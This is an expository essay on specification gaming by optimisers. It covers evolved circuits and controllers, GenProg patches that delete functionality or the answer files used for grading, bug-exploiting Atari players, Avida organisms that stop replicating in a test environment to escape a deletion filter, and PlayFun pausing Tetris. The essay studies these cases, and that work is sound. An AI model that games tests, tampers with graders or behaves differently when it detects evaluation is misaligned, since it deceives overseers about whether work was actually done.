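The averages are rough because they come from only 20 simulated copies of each lens, but the evolved lens lost its whole advantage once manufacturing errors were included. The score was calculated for a perfect copy of each design, so tolerance to errors didn't count. The human experts' specifications didn't include it either, but an experienced designer discards shapes that look hard to make. Thibault and colleagues suggest adding sensitivity to errors as a second score.

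### An aircraft brake with no force

In 1997 Robert Feldt, a software engineer at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, began evolving programs to control the brakes that stop a landing aircraft with a cable. In *Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming* (Feldt, 1998), each program had to set a new brake pressure for every 10 metres of cable and stop the aircraft within 335 metres. It was not supposed to subject the pilot to a deceleration of more than 2.8 g, put more than 360 kilonewtons on the cable or exceed the aircraft's structural limit. A simulator tested each program on 25 combinations of mass and speed and added penalty points for each violation, so a perfect program would score zero.

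Feldt expected a long search, but Lehman and colleagues report that nearly perfect programs appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. The cause was numeric overflow. A computer stores a number in a fixed amount of space, and a number too big for that space can roll over to zero, like the mileage counter of an old car. Some programs braked so violently that the calculated force on the aircraft's hook rolled over, and the simulator recorded a landing with no strain on the aircraft or the pilot.

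A short calculation exposes the error. An aircraft that lands at speed v and stops within a distance d must slow down at an average rate of

v² / 2d

Stopping from 100 metres per second within 335 metres requires an average deceleration of about 15 metres per second squared, or 1.5 g, so the force in a real landing of that kind cannot be zero. But the penalties for distance and force were calculated separately and then added, which could not show that the two values were inconsistent.

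Feldt's published results look much more like those of a hard problem. The best of 80 evolved programs failed on 392 of 10,000 test landings, and the average program failed on about 1,300. Feldt warns that the simulator and scoring code must be free of errors, since every program depends on them. A follow-up paper, *Genetic Programming as an Explorative Tool in Early Software Development Phases* (Feldt, 1999), used 400 evolved programs to question the requirements. For example, none of the programs overloaded the cable, so a weaker and cheaper cable might be enough.

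### Thompson's circuit

Evolution can also produce surprises on physical hardware. Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex tested every candidate circuit on a real chip, a grid of small logic cells that a computer can rewire by loading a new string of bits. In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996), the circuit had to distinguish a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz tone by giving a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. Thompson allowed it 100 cells, specified by 1,800 bits, and no clock. The task was difficult because each cell reacts within a few billionths of a second, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts a thousandth of a second.

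For each candidate, the equipment played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order and added up the output voltage over each burst. The score was

score = |k₁ · S₁ − k₂ · S₁₀| / 10

S₁ is the total for the five slow tones and S₁₀ is the total for the five fast ones. The bars mean that only the size of the difference counts, so the circuit could use 5 volts to signal either tone.

Thompson chose the constants k₁ and k₂, which differ by less than 1%, to close a loophole in advance. A circuit that merely copies its input to its output is useless and should score zero, because both tones are high half the time. Small measurement effects gave it slightly more than zero, and the population would have got stuck on that circuit, so Thompson adjusted the constants until it scored zero. An earlier scoring rule, which checked only whether the output was above or below a threshold, had failed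 because it gave no credit for small improvements.

After about 4,100 generations the output looked perfect on an oscilloscope. Thompson then froze cells to test which ones mattered, and found that 32 did. Some of these had no wired path to the output, yet freezing them made the circuit worse. Thompson suggests that they affected their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling.

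The circuit was also sensitive to temperature. Thompson found that it worked perfectly over the 10-degree range that the chip had experienced during evolution, but began to make errors at 43 °C, with a light bulb next to the chip, and at 23.5 °C, with the laboratory windows open on a cool evening. This is less sensitive than the usual account suggests. Lehman and colleagues, for example, write that the circuit worked only in the temperature conditions of the laboratory. When Thompson loaded the circuit onto a different part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%, and 100 more generations restored a perfect score.

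The score measured what Thompson wanted, but only on one part of one chip and at the temperatures of those few weeks. Thompson proposed to fix this by testing each candidate on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages. The original circuit hardly counts as a cheat, since Thompson had dropped the usual design rules so that circuits could use any physical property of the silicon.

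### An oscillator that was a radio

Paul Layzell went further and evolved circuits from ten transistors on a board of programmable switches. The goal was an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady signal by itself, at 25 kilohertz and without capacitors. Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (2002), give the score as

score = a + k · (f_min / f_max) · (f_target − |f_target − f|)

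for frequencies above 60 hertz, and as a alone for anything lower. Here a is the average strength of the output, f is its average frequency, and k is a constant. f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest frequencies in 20 samples, so their ratio is 1 for a steady signal. A steady signal at 20 kilohertz would earn 80% of the highest possible frequency bonus.

Layzell included *a* because a random network of transistors almost never oscillates, and early trials that rewarded only oscillation failed. Rewarding any strong output, even noise, gave selection differences to act on. But it also rewarded amplifiers, and some circuits picked up and amplified radio waves from nearby computers. The 20 samples, taken 100 microseconds apart, covered only 2 milliseconds, and the radio signals were steady enough over that time to score well. On an oscilloscope, the same output was weak and its frequency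 fluctuated rapidly.

The metal tracks on the circuit board served as the radio's aerial. They were connected to an open switch with a resistance of at least 100 million ohms, which made the circuit extremely sensitive. In many of the circuits that did not oscillate, the output voltage rose when someone brought a hand close.

The experimenters had set the 60-hertz limit to exclude hum from the British mains supply, which is at 50 hertz, but the limit did not exclude signals at higher frequencies. Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators, within 1% of the target frequency and with an output of at least 100 millivolts. The radio circuits reached only 10 to 50 millivolts, so they would have failed this final standard, but the score included no minimum output. Adding one to the score or sampling for longer would probably have helped.

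Some other evolved circuits worked only while connected to the oscilloscope measuring them, because it gave them a path to ground. Others stopped working when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench.

Bird and Layzell treat the radio as a success because they were interested in how new sense organs evolve, and the device had a sensor that nobody had designed. They argue that a simulation could not have produced it, because a programmer has to decide beforehand which parts of the surroundings can affect the circuit.

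### Programs that pass their tests

Researchers have counted how often exploits occur in program repair, which striking cases like these cannot show. The best-known repair system, GenProg, takes a buggy program and a set of tests. It deletes, inserts and swaps statements at random, and breeds from the versions that pass the most tests. Lehman and colleagues recount three anecdotes about it.

In the first story, GenProg was used to repair a faulty sorting program, and the tests checked whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which passed because it contained no numbers in the wrong order. A test that also checked whether every input number appeared in the output would have caught this.

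Another experiment compared each program's output with correct answers stored in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly had perfect scores although they were plainly broken. One program had deleted the answer files when it ran, and the scoring code gave full marks when there were no answers to compare against.

Selection had little to do with this apparent sabotage. A single random change was enough to delete the files, and the scoring code then gave every candidate a perfect score, so the program that deleted them gained no advantage over the others. In terms of the Price equation, the covariance between deleting files and leaving copies would have been about zero.

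In the last case, the researchers had limited processor time to stop programs from running indefinitely. GenProg produced programs that slept forever, which stayed within the limit because a sleeping program uses no processor time. A limit on elapsed time would have stopped them. Lehman and colleagues say that the researchers eventually got properly repaired programs in all three cases, after they changed the scoring or banned certain behaviour.

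Le Goues and colleagues (2012), in *A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair*, reported that GenProg had fixed 55 of 105 real bugs in large open-source programs. Zichao Qi, Fan Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, re-examined those patches and the ones from two similar tools. They first checked whether each patched program gave the right output on the tests it had supposedly passed. Many did not, partly because some test scripts checked only that the program finished without reporting an error. They then read the remaining patches to see whether each one fixed its bug.

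Of the 55 bugs GenProg was credited with repairing, only 18 had a patch that passed the tests properly, and only 2 had a correct patch. Of the 110 GenProg patches that passed properly, 104 amounted to a single change that deleted some of the program's functionality. If a feature crashes on one test and no other test needs it, removing the feature is enough to pass them all. Some of the deletions also removed security checks.

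To see how far deletion alone could go, Qi, Long and colleagues built Kali, a tool that does nothing else. It found patches that passed the tests for 27 of the 105 bugs and correct patches for 3, at least matching GenProg on both counts. Most of GenProg's apparent successes in this benchmark were of the same general kind as the empty list.

Bad patches still pass weak tests, though much less often. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, examined patches from three tools based on language models and found that 7.8% of the patches counted as correct failed the developers' full set of tests. In another check, 29.6% of the patches that had passed made the program behave differently from the human repair, and the researchers judged 28.6% of those certainly wrong. Altogether, they estimate that weak tests raised the tools' reported success rates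 by 6.2 percentage points.

### Random search and the creativity of evolution

GenProg's exploits are often presented as examples of evolution's creativity, which raises the question of how much evolution contributed. For *The Strength of Random Search on Automated Program Repair* (2014), Yuhua Qi, Xiaoguang Mao and colleagues built a tool that makes the same kinds of change as GenProg but doesn't breed from the better candidates. It tries random patches one at a time and drops each as soon as it fails a test. On 23 of 24 real bugs from seven programs, random search needed fewer attempts and fewer test runs than GenProg to find a patch that passed.

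A likely reason is that the score rarely distinguished one candidate program from another. If a bug causes one test to fail, a half-finished repair usually fails the same test and scores no better than the original program. Many random changes also leave the test results unchanged. Forrest and coauthors (2013) call this mutational robustness and suggest that it partly explains why evolutionary repair works. They generated altered programs that still passed their tests, and some of the alterations repaired bugs that the tests did not cover.

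GenProg's exploits probably owe more to the tests and the available changes than to a sophisticated search. When a single deletion is enough to pass the tests, GenProg can find it by generating many variants and keeping the one that scores best.

By contrast, a random search of the same size seems very unlikely to have found Thompson's circuit, though he did not run one. The experiment tested roughly 245,000 of about 10⁵⁴² possible 1,800-bit strings, and none of the 50 random circuits in the first generation showed any ability to tell the tones apart. The scoring rule rewarded small improvements, and selection accumulated them over thousands of generations.

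Lehman and colleagues call something creative if it is both original and effective. This definition applies to products, so a patch found by random search can meet it as well as one found by evolution. They also say that evolution lacks the foresight and intentions of a human inventor. Comparing evolution with random search is a sensible minimum test for calling the search itself creative, but few of the anecdotes include that comparison.

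### Whether a bug counts

One could object that several of these cases are plain software bugs. Feldt's simulator had an arithmetic error, and the physicists' model had a flaw. On this view, there may be nothing left to learn about objectives once the code is fixed, and the real world has no simulator to break.

Krakovna and colleagues reply that the underlying problem is the designer's false assumption, not the bug. The designer often makes this assumption without noticing, and the system's behaviour depends on it being true. In their example, the designers of a program that manages road traffic assume that the routing system has no security holes. Krakovna and colleagues count the choice of training environment as part of the task specification, along with the reward. On this view, Feldt's specification included the false claim that the simulator calculated forces correctly.

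The hardware cases support this reply. Thompson and Layzell used no simulator, and the radio waves in Layzell's laboratory obeyed the laws of physics. The assumption that a steady signal at the output must come from an oscillator was wrong. The files deleted in the GenProg case were also on a real computer.

Selection also makes such bugs matter more. The physicists could have used their carbon model for years on sensible arrangements without meeting the flaw.

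Still, the reply makes specification gaming a very broad category. If every unstated assumption is part of the specification, then so is the temperature of Thompson's laboratory, and almost any failure of an optimised system outside its test conditions will qualify. Dharna and colleagues draw a narrower distinction between gaming the training signal and breaking the constraints that the designer meant the environment to impose. The distinction matters because the two kinds need different repairs. The empty list is an example of the first, and the sorting test needed a better definition of success. The deleted answer files are an example of the second, and they needed only protection from the programs under test.

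## Evolved controllers and digital organisms

Unlike a repaired sorting program, which runs once and stops, evolved game players, simulated animals and digital organisms repeatedly take in information, act on it, and face the situation their action created. Their controllers could in principle track the score and choose actions that raise it. Whether any evolved controller does this depends on how it works internally.

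### Three tests for pursuit of a score

Three tests would help. A researcher could check whether any of the controller's inputs contain its score, and could look inside the controller for a quantity that represents the score and affects its actions. After selection has ended, the researcher could also change what earns points without altering the controller, and see whether its behaviour shifts towards what now earns them.

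Each test can mislead, because a controller without the score among its inputs might estimate it from other information, and one that receives the score may ignore it or use it for something else.

A two-armed bandit, a slot machine with two levers, illustrates the changed-score test. The left lever pays 1 and the right lever pays nothing. A small network with no inputs chooses between them, and training makes it pull left almost every time. The researcher then stops the training and swaps the payoffs. The network keeps pulling left and earns almost nothing. Training strengthened the tendency to pull left because that lever paid, but the finished network contains only the tendency and nothing that refers to the payoff.

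Turning training back on would not help much at first. The textbook rule given earlier changes the weights in proportion to the reward, and every left pull now earns zero, so left pulls change nothing. If the network pulls right once in 1,000 tries, it will take 1,000 pulls on average to get a reward it can learn from. An evolutionary algorithm that selected such networks for their winnings would produce the same fixed habit.

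Now suppose the network has a memory, receives the reward from each pull as an input, and trains on a machine whose payoffs swap from time to time. Even with its weights frozen, it will pull the wrong lever perhaps five times after a swap and then switch to the other. So a training process with no goals of its own can produce a controller whose behaviour follows the reward, and so can evolution.

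A one-line program that repeats its last choice until five pulls in a row give no reward would switch just as promptly, and few people would say it was trying to win. To show that a controller pursues its score, a researcher would have to change the rewards in several ways, including some that never occurred during selection.

### A player with the score on its screen

In the Atari game Q\*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of platforms while being chased by enemies. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) used a simple evolution strategy from the 1970s to evolve players for this and seven other Atari games. Their program made 798 noisy copies of a network with about 1.7 million weights and had each copy play one game. It then used a weighted average of the 50 best copies as the starting point for the next round.

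One of the resulting Q\*bert players collected some points and then stopped trying to finish the level. It waited until an enemy was next to it, then jumped off the edge, and the enemy followed and died. Chrabaszcz and colleagues write that the player lost a life each time but earned enough points for a new one. Lehman and colleagues, who include two of the same three researchers, say that a bug kept the game from counting the lost life. Either way, the player could repeat the cycle until time ran out.

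Another evolved player, in Q\*bert, finished the first level in a particular order and then hopped around, apparently at random. Instead of moving on to the next level, the game made the platforms blink and kept awarding points, for a total of nearly a million. The previous best result was about 24,000. According to Lehman and colleagues, even the game's original developers, who had worked on a different version, did not know of the bug.

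The network's input was the last four screens, shrunk and converted to greyscale. *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that Atari screens often display the score, as in Amidar, Breakout and Seaquest, and adds that the score shouldn't be a major factor in how a policy plays. Q\*bert also displays its score, so unless cropping removed the digits, the score was in the player's input and the player passes the input test.

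An experiment on an agent trained by reinforcement learning shows that this proves little. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, studied an agent that played Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man. They used saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that most affect a network's output. The displayed score was often as prominent on these maps as the player's character. The agent may have learned to associate a rising score with reward, or it may have used the score as a clock. Amidar is deterministic, so the agent could have used the score to track how far it had got in a familiar sequence and which move came next.

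Atrey and colleagues then altered the displayed score while the agent played. They reset it to zero at intervals, replaced it with random numbers, held it fixed, or made it count down from 3,000. Every alteration changed the agent's reward, usually because the agent died early, and the displays that jumped around clearly lowered it. But the saliency maps hardly changed. The experiment doesn't settle which explanation is right, but it shows that a displayed score can affect how an agent plays even if the agent isn't trying to raise it. An agent that used the score only to track time, for example, would also do worse when the score was scrambled.

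The million-point game of Q\*bert was a similar experiment, though an accidental one. The game's counter resets to zero after 99,999, so it must have rolled over about nine times. The player kept collecting points anyway. A player that chose its moves to keep the displayed number high might have reacted to the resets, although one that responded only to increases might not have.

The internal-state test depends on what the evolved network's outputs represent. The network has almost the same layout as the deep Q-networks mentioned earlier, and both play whichever action has the highest output. A deep Q-network's outputs are predictions of the score, whereas in the evolved network only the order of the outputs mattered. Doubling every output, or adding 1,000 to each, would not change any move, or therefore the score, so selection could not favour outputs that matched a number of points. Such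 outputs might still have arisen by chance.

Chrabaszcz and colleagues kept the scoring the same but varied the start of each game by adding up to 30 idle steps. The network that exploited the bug failed to trigger it in 22 of 30 games. Its average over all 30 was about 263,000 points, roughly what eight games near a million and 22 poor ones would give. A short delay was enough to spoil the routine, which suggests that the network had learned a sequence of moves that happened to work. This is weak evidence, because a human player who had stumbled on the bug might also fail to repeat it.

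The evolved players of Seaquest, a submarine game, seem to rely even more on a fixed routine. In most runs, the submarine dived to the bottom and fired left and right until it ran out of oxygen, although surviving longer would have given it more chances to score.

### Exploits with no use for the score

In 1997 the students in Risto Miikkulainen's AI class at the University of Texas at Austin held a tournament of five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board. Lehman and colleagues report that one entry was an evolved neural network. It took the board as input and output the coordinates of its move through units with an exponential response, so it could output moves very far away. If such a unit outputs eˣ, then x = 3 gives a coordinate of about 20, and x = 10 gives about 22,000.

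The other programs enlarged their stored copy of the board to include each new move. A grid of 22,000 by 22,000 has 484 million squares, which at one byte each would take several times the memory of an ordinary computer of the time. The opponents crashed and forfeited, so networks that opened with a distant move won often and left more offspring.

The network had no information about its opponents' memory and did not need any. If the students had fixed their programs after evolution ended, the frozen network would presumably have kept opening with the same move, even though it no longer worked.

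Ecarlat and colleagues evolved controllers for a robot arm, aiming to move a small box to as many places on a table as possible. They used MAP-Elites, an evolutionary algorithm that stores the best candidate it has found for each of many different behaviours. In a follow-up experiment, they disabled the arm's gripper so that it could not open or close, and expected the arm to push the box around clumsily. Lehman and colleagues report that some controllers instead swept the arm across the table fast enough for the box to force the fingers apart and lodge between them. The arm could then carry the box to a broad range of places.

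A single controller could not easily have represented this objective, because the number of places reached is a property of the whole collection, and each controller fills one entry in the table without access to the others. A controller may well have responded to the position of the arm or the box, but nothing in the account indicates that it responded to the count. The box did reach the new places, so the controllers met the stated goal and broke only the researchers' restriction.

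Sims's simulated swimmers exploited an error in arithmetic. A physics simulator moves time forward in short steps. The Euler method, which Lehman and colleagues say Sims used at first, treats speeds and forces as constant during each step. For a part that swings back and forth like a weight on a spring, this adds a little energy every time:

energy after a step = energy before · (1 + ω²Δt²)

Here Δt is the length of the step, and ω is 2π times the number of swings per second. With steps of 0.01 seconds, a part that swings once a second gains about 0.4% per step, and one that swings five times a second gains about 10%. Sims's creatures were more complicated than a weight on a spring, and the simulated water slowed them, but fast movements still produced the largest errors. Creatures that quickly twitched small parts of their bodies swam at impossible speeds.

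Some of Sims's other creatures knocked two corners of their bodies together, and a bug in the collision code threw them into the air. Cheney and colleagues had a related problem with soft robots made of cells. Their simulator used longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. Robots evolved with so few cells that they sank into the floor between steps. The simulator pushed them back out, and the resulting vibration carried them across the ground.

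Like the walkers, Sims's swimmers had no sensor for their speed, nor any for the simulator's errors. Some of their neurons could integrate or differentiate a signal, so a creature might conceivably have estimated its own progress, but twitching works equally well without an estimate. After Sims repaired the simulator, the population evolved other ways of swimming under continued selection. An unmodified twitching creature would presumably still twitch in the repaired simulator.

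The game players, the arm and the swimmers all have controllers, so unlike lenses and molecules, they could have a goal. But there is no evidence that any of these controllers represents its score.

### A count that matches the score

Evolution can produce controllers with useful internal states. Grabowski and colleagues evolved digital organisms, small programs that had to follow a trail of nutrients. An organism earned points for covering more of the trail and lost some for stepping off it. Lehman and colleagues report that an organism could sense whether there was a nutrient beneath it and which way to turn, but not whether the trail had ended, so Grabowski's team expected even the best organism to take one step too many. However, one organism got a perfect score by counting its steps and stopping exactly at the end.

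While the organism is on the trail, its step count and its score both rise with the distance it has covered, so a researcher who found the counter could easily mistake it for a representation of the score. A longer trail would distinguish the two, because an organism pursuing points would keep walking past the end of the old trail, while one that stops after a fixed number of steps would stop there.

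### Reward as a sign of what comes next

The foraging networks mentioned earlier are a harder case, because they received reward while they acted. In *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills*, Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune (2015) wanted to evolve networks that could learn new things without forgetting old ones. Each network met food items one at a time and either ate or ignored them. Its score was the number of nutritious items it ate minus the number of poisonous ones. The researchers randomly chose which items were poisonous in each lifetime, so a network could not inherit knowledge of which ones to eat.

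In the published design, the agent's network had ten inputs. Eight showed which item was present. The ninth fired when the agent had just eaten something nutritious, and the tenth when it had just eaten poison.

Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment in which food and poison always alternated, a flaw the researchers later corrected. Before the correction, some networks did very well with hardly any connections and ignored most of the information about the food. A network could succeed by basing each choice on the opposite of its last reward.

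One rule that fits this account is to skip the item after a reward and eat at all other times. The network eats the food, receives a reward and skips the poison. Skipping produces no signal, so the network eats the next item, which is food again. If it starts out of step and eats poison, it also eats the next item, which is food, and makes no mistakes from then on.

In the published design, each food item had its own input neuron, and these networks failed to learn which of those neurons went with food. *Specification Gaming Examples* describes them as having failed to learn features of the "input images", but the design used no images.

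They pass the input test more clearly than any of the other exploiters, because the two signals mark every rise and fall in the score. Whether they pass the internal-state test is harder to judge. The network keeps some trace of its last reward, which affects its next action, but the trace works as a clue about the next item. Reward makes the network less likely to eat, because poison always comes after food on this schedule.

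The outcome of a changed-score test would depend on the change. If the researchers swapped the nutritious and poisonous items after evolution but kept them alternating, the network would eat one poisonous item, receive a punishment, eat the next item, and from then on eat only the nutritious ones. Its behaviour would follow the score, like that of the bandit player with a memory.

Shuffling the items would change the result. In the published design, each day has two nutritious and two poisonous items in random order. Averaged over the six possible orders, the skip-after-reward rule earns a sixth of a point per day, while perfect eating earns two points. A controller that pursued reward would have to start using the food's identity once the order stopped helping, but a network with almost no connections from its food inputs cannot do this.

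Ellefsen and colleagues did shuffle the items, and evolved new networks under those conditions. They scored the networks on a scale where eating everything or nothing gets 0.5 and perfect eating gets 1. The skip-after-reward rule would score about 0.54. Over 80 new lifetimes, each with a fresh assignment of food and poison, their final networks had a median score of 0.78, or 0.94 if evolution also penalised extra connections, so the networks did adjust to changes in which items were food.

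They did this by altering their own connections during life. The rule for each adjustable connection was

Δw = η · m · aᵢ · aⱼ

where Δw is the change in the connection's strength, aᵢ and aⱼ are the activities of the neurons at its two ends, and η is a constant. The factor m comes from special neurons that evolution could wire to the reward and punishment inputs. When m is zero, the connection stays as it is. When m is positive, a connection between two active neurons grows stronger, and when m is negative it grows weaker. With suitable wiring, a reward therefore strengthens the link between the item just eaten and the decision to eat it.

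This resembles reinforcement learning inside a single lifetime. The reward signal arrives after the action and changes the network for next time, so this isn't quite the same as choosing an action because it will raise the reward. The design doesn't require the network to predict future reward. Still, these networks come closer to following their score than any of the exploiters do. The exploit disappeared when the researchers changed the task so that learning from reward was the only way to do well.

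### Organisms that stopped when tested

Charles Ofria of Michigan State University works with Avida, a system in which short computer programs copy themselves, mutate and compete. According to the science magazine Discover (2005), Avida feeds numbers to these digital organisms, and an organism that performs a useful calculation, such as adding two of the numbers, reproduces faster. The researchers choose which calculations to reward.

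Ofria wanted to study how organisms withstand harmful mutations, without the added effect of mutations that sped up replication. Lehman and colleagues report that he programmed the system to pause after every mutation and run the mutant in a separate test environment. If the mutant copied itself faster than its parent, the system deleted it. This should have stopped replication rates from rising, but after staying level for a while, they began to climb.

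The test environment always supplied the same numbers, and some organisms had evolved to halt when they received them. Lehman and colleagues say these organisms stopped replicating, whereas Ofria told Discover that they stopped processing numbers. Either response would make a fast organism look slow. The main environment supplied different numbers, so the organisms ran at full speed there.

Unlike Sims's falling creatures, these programs responded to information that distinguished a test from ordinary life. But an instruction such as "if the first number is 17, stop" would be enough to produce this behaviour, and it doesn't refer to replication rates or deletion. Fast mutants passed the filter only if they had such an instruction.

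Ofria next changed the test to draw its numbers from the same random distribution as the main environment. This was close to a changed-score test, except that selection was still running. The change helped, presumably because organisms that relied on the old numbers could no longer tell when to stop. But replication rates kept rising because some organisms performed the speed-up calculation only part of the time.

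An organism could, for example, calculate only when one of its input numbers is odd. Suppose this happens on half of its runs. The system tests the organism on a single run, so there is a 50% chance that it doesn't calculate, looks no faster than its parent and survives. If it does calculate, it looks faster and the system deletes it.

A 50% chance of deletion seems like a high price, but the lineage pays it only when a mutation triggers a test. Exact copies of a survivor are not mutants, so they go untested. Suppose that the calculation doubles the number of offspring an organism leaves. A lineage that calculates half the time then multiplies 1.5 times as fast in each generation as a lineage that never calculates. After n generations without another mutation, its expected size relative to the other lineage is

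½ · 1.5ⁿ

The ½ is the chance of passing the test. It applies only once, at the start, while the gain compounds with each generation. The expression therefore equals 0.75 after one generation, about 1.1 after two and about 29 after ten.

If the organism calculates a fraction p of the time, its chance of passing is 1 − p and the expected size becomes

(1 − p)(1 + p)ⁿ

An organism that always calculates has p = 1, so the system always deletes it. The best value is p = (n − 1)/(n + 1), where n is the number of generations between mutations, so a lineage that mutates less often should calculate more often. The best p is 0.5 when n is 3 and about 0.82 when n is 10.

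Mutation produces variants that calculate more or less often, and those that do so at a frequency suited to the mutation rate leave more descendants. Each organism bears the risk, but it doesn't need to represent that risk or the later benefit to its lineage.

Ofria eventually solved the problem by monitoring replication in the main environment instead of in a separate test. During the run, the system followed each lineage and deleted any organism that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

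This case fits the definition of specification gaming fairly well, because the surviving organisms satisfied Ofria's rule for deleting mutants without producing the result he intended.

### Cannibals without an objective

PolyWorld, an artificial-life simulation that Larry Yaeger described in 1994, is harder to fit into the definition of specification gaming. *Specification Gaming Examples* reports that the simulated creatures needed energy to survive but used none in giving birth. One species evolved to move very little and spend most of its time mating. Its members ate their children or mated with them to produce more.

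This worked because giving birth took no energy from the parent. Suppose that a newborn contains 10 units of energy, and that a parent uses 3 units in the time it takes to produce and eat one. The parent gains 7 units each time and never has to look for food. If the parent had to supply the newborn's 10 units, eating it would at best return them, and the parent would still lose the 3 units it used.

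PolyWorld is one of the cases mentioned earlier that have no written objective. Its cannibals seem to have exploited an error in how the world's rules accounted for energy, which is a more accurate description than specification gaming. One could argue that Yaeger wanted a lifelike ecology and that births that took no energy from the parents were a poor specification of it. But on that view, almost any unwelcome surprise in an artificial world would count as specification gaming, even if nobody had said what the creatures were supposed to do.

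An individual cannibal might still have had something like a goal. If it sensed its own energy and ate more when that energy ran low, it could pass versions of all three tests with energy in place of the score. But selection preserves whatever leaves descendants, not energy, and a species that ate all of its children would soon have died out, however well fed its members were.

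## Planners and other programs that compute a score as they act

A planner calculates its score before every move because its programmer wrote the calculation into it, whereas nobody has shown that any of the evolved exploiters does this. The argument that nothing in the system represents the score therefore does not apply to planners. Three of the five planner entries in the master list concern PlayFun, a program by the computer scientist Tom Murphy that plays Nintendo Entertainment System games. Just before losing a game of Tetris, PlayFun paused the game and never resumed.

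### Search inside a controller

In the LessWrong post *Selection vs Control*, Abram Demski distinguishes two processes that people tend to group together as optimisation. In selection, a process can build any option, find out how good it is and then try another, and only the final choice counts. Selection includes any search that compares explicit options, not just the copying step in an evolutionary algorithm. In control, the system gets one attempt. A heat-seeking missile, for example, follows a single path, and every turn affects which turns it can make later.

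Sims's breeding program was a selection process in this sense, and each creature was a controller. A chess program is both, because it plays one real game in which every move counts but picks each move by trying many continuations on an internal board. Demski considers such internal search the best way known to build a powerful controller. The search compares predictions, so it can do only as well as the model that supplies them, but the program wins or loses in the real game.

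*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) uses a similar idea to define an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". Planning algorithms meet this definition. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimiser because its designer did the searching. Since the definition concerns a system's internal structure, we cannot tell from behaviour alone whether a system meets it.

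Demski doubts that this is the right definition. A guided missile might track its target with a simple model of the world and steer by a fixed formula. By this definition it would have no goal, however reliably it hit its targets, because it would do no search. Hubinger and colleagues themselves say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a system to have a coherent objective. Their definition is still useful for sorting the cases on the lists, because it identifies systems that rank options with a stored objective.

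### How PlayFun came to pause Tetris

*The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* (Murphy, 2013) describes PlayFun, a program that derived an objective from a short recording of a person playing a game. Murphy did not give it the rules of any game. The paper was presented at SIGBOVIK, a humorous computer-science conference, with a disclaimer that the work was real.

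The console has 2,048 bytes of main memory, and games keep facts such as the level number and the player's position at fixed places in it. Murphy assumed that winning always makes some of these numbers go up. A single byte is often not enough to show this. In *Super Mario Bros.*, level 1-4 leads to level 2-1, so the second number falls as the player advances. Murphy therefore compared lists of bytes in the way a dictionary orders words:

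(w₁, l₁) < (w₂, l₂) if w₁ < w₂, or if w₁ = w₂ and l₁ < l₂

Here w is the world and l is the level within it. The second number matters only when the first is tied.

A companion program, learnfun, built such lists automatically. It started with an empty list and added memory locations at random, as long as the resulting order never went down during the recording and each new location broke at least one tie, until no more locations qualified. Learnfun made 50 lists from the whole recording. It made others from parts of the recording, because some useful numbers, such as Mario's position, fall now and then. It weighted each list by how much its value rose from the start of the recording to the end. The weighted lists together formed PlayFun's objective.

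PlayFun chose its moves using an emulator, a program that imitates the console and can save and restore a game at any point. It kept 40 possible futures, each a sequence of button presses lasting about 1 to 13 seconds, initially built from snippets of the human player's input. The first sixth of a second of each future was a candidate for the next move.

PlayFun ran each candidate in the emulator and then ran all 40 futures from the resulting state. It compared the memory at the end of each future with the memory at the start and added up the improvements, counting only the futures that made progress. After committing to the candidate with the highest total, it threw out the worst futures, extended the others and started again. With 40 candidates, this meant up to 1,600 simulated continuations for each sixth of a second of play. Sixteen seconds of play took about an hour to compute.

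In Tetris, PlayFun dropped pieces in bad places and never completed a line, perhaps because the game awards a few points for each piece, wherever it lands. When the next piece was about to end the game, PlayFun pressed Start and left the game paused. It could press Start because the human player had used that button to get through the menus, which put it among the recorded snippets.

Murphy does not explain why pausing won the comparison in Tetris, but suggests that in another game, *Bubble Bobble*, pausing probably looks like modest progress because numbers such as the position in the music keep rising. Murphy also found what seemed to be frame counters among the objectives for Tetris. If the stack is at the top of the screen and every future in which the next piece falls leads to a game-over screen where none of the weighted lists is higher than before, a candidate that lets the piece fall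 scores zero. If pausing lets even one counter keep rising, a candidate that pauses scores slightly more than zero and wins.

On this account, PlayFun had no concept of losing. It still chose which button to press by comparing the future in which the game ended with the one in which it stayed paused, whereas Sims's creatures fell over without making any such comparison.

Pausing helped PlayFun in *Bubble Bobble*. The program waited about a thousand frames while it replaced bad futures with new random ones, then resumed when it found a good one and killed three monsters. It also kept dying early in the game, because losing a life was a fast way to get back to a corner of the screen. The master list's description, that the program "deliberately dies", is fair in the limited sense that PlayFun could rank what happened after a death above the alternatives. It could do this because Murphy made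 the futures long enough to include the character's return.

The emulator predicted the game exactly, so the fault in Tetris lay in the objective. Murphy discovered by accident how much the objective mattered. In *Super Mario Bros.*, Mario kept getting stuck on a ledge with four coins, and six weekends of work had not fixed this. While writing the paper, Murphy found a bug that gave too much weight to objectives that started high. After he corrected the weights, Mario collected the coins, jumped back down and finished the level.

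### Planning with a learned model

A robot in a kitchen has no exact emulator of the kitchen, but it can learn a model from records of its past actions and their results, and plan with that model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the standard method, model-predictive control. At every step, the controller picks the sequence of actions with the highest predicted reward, carries out only the first action, observes the result and plans again. The new observation lets it correct for errors in the last prediction.

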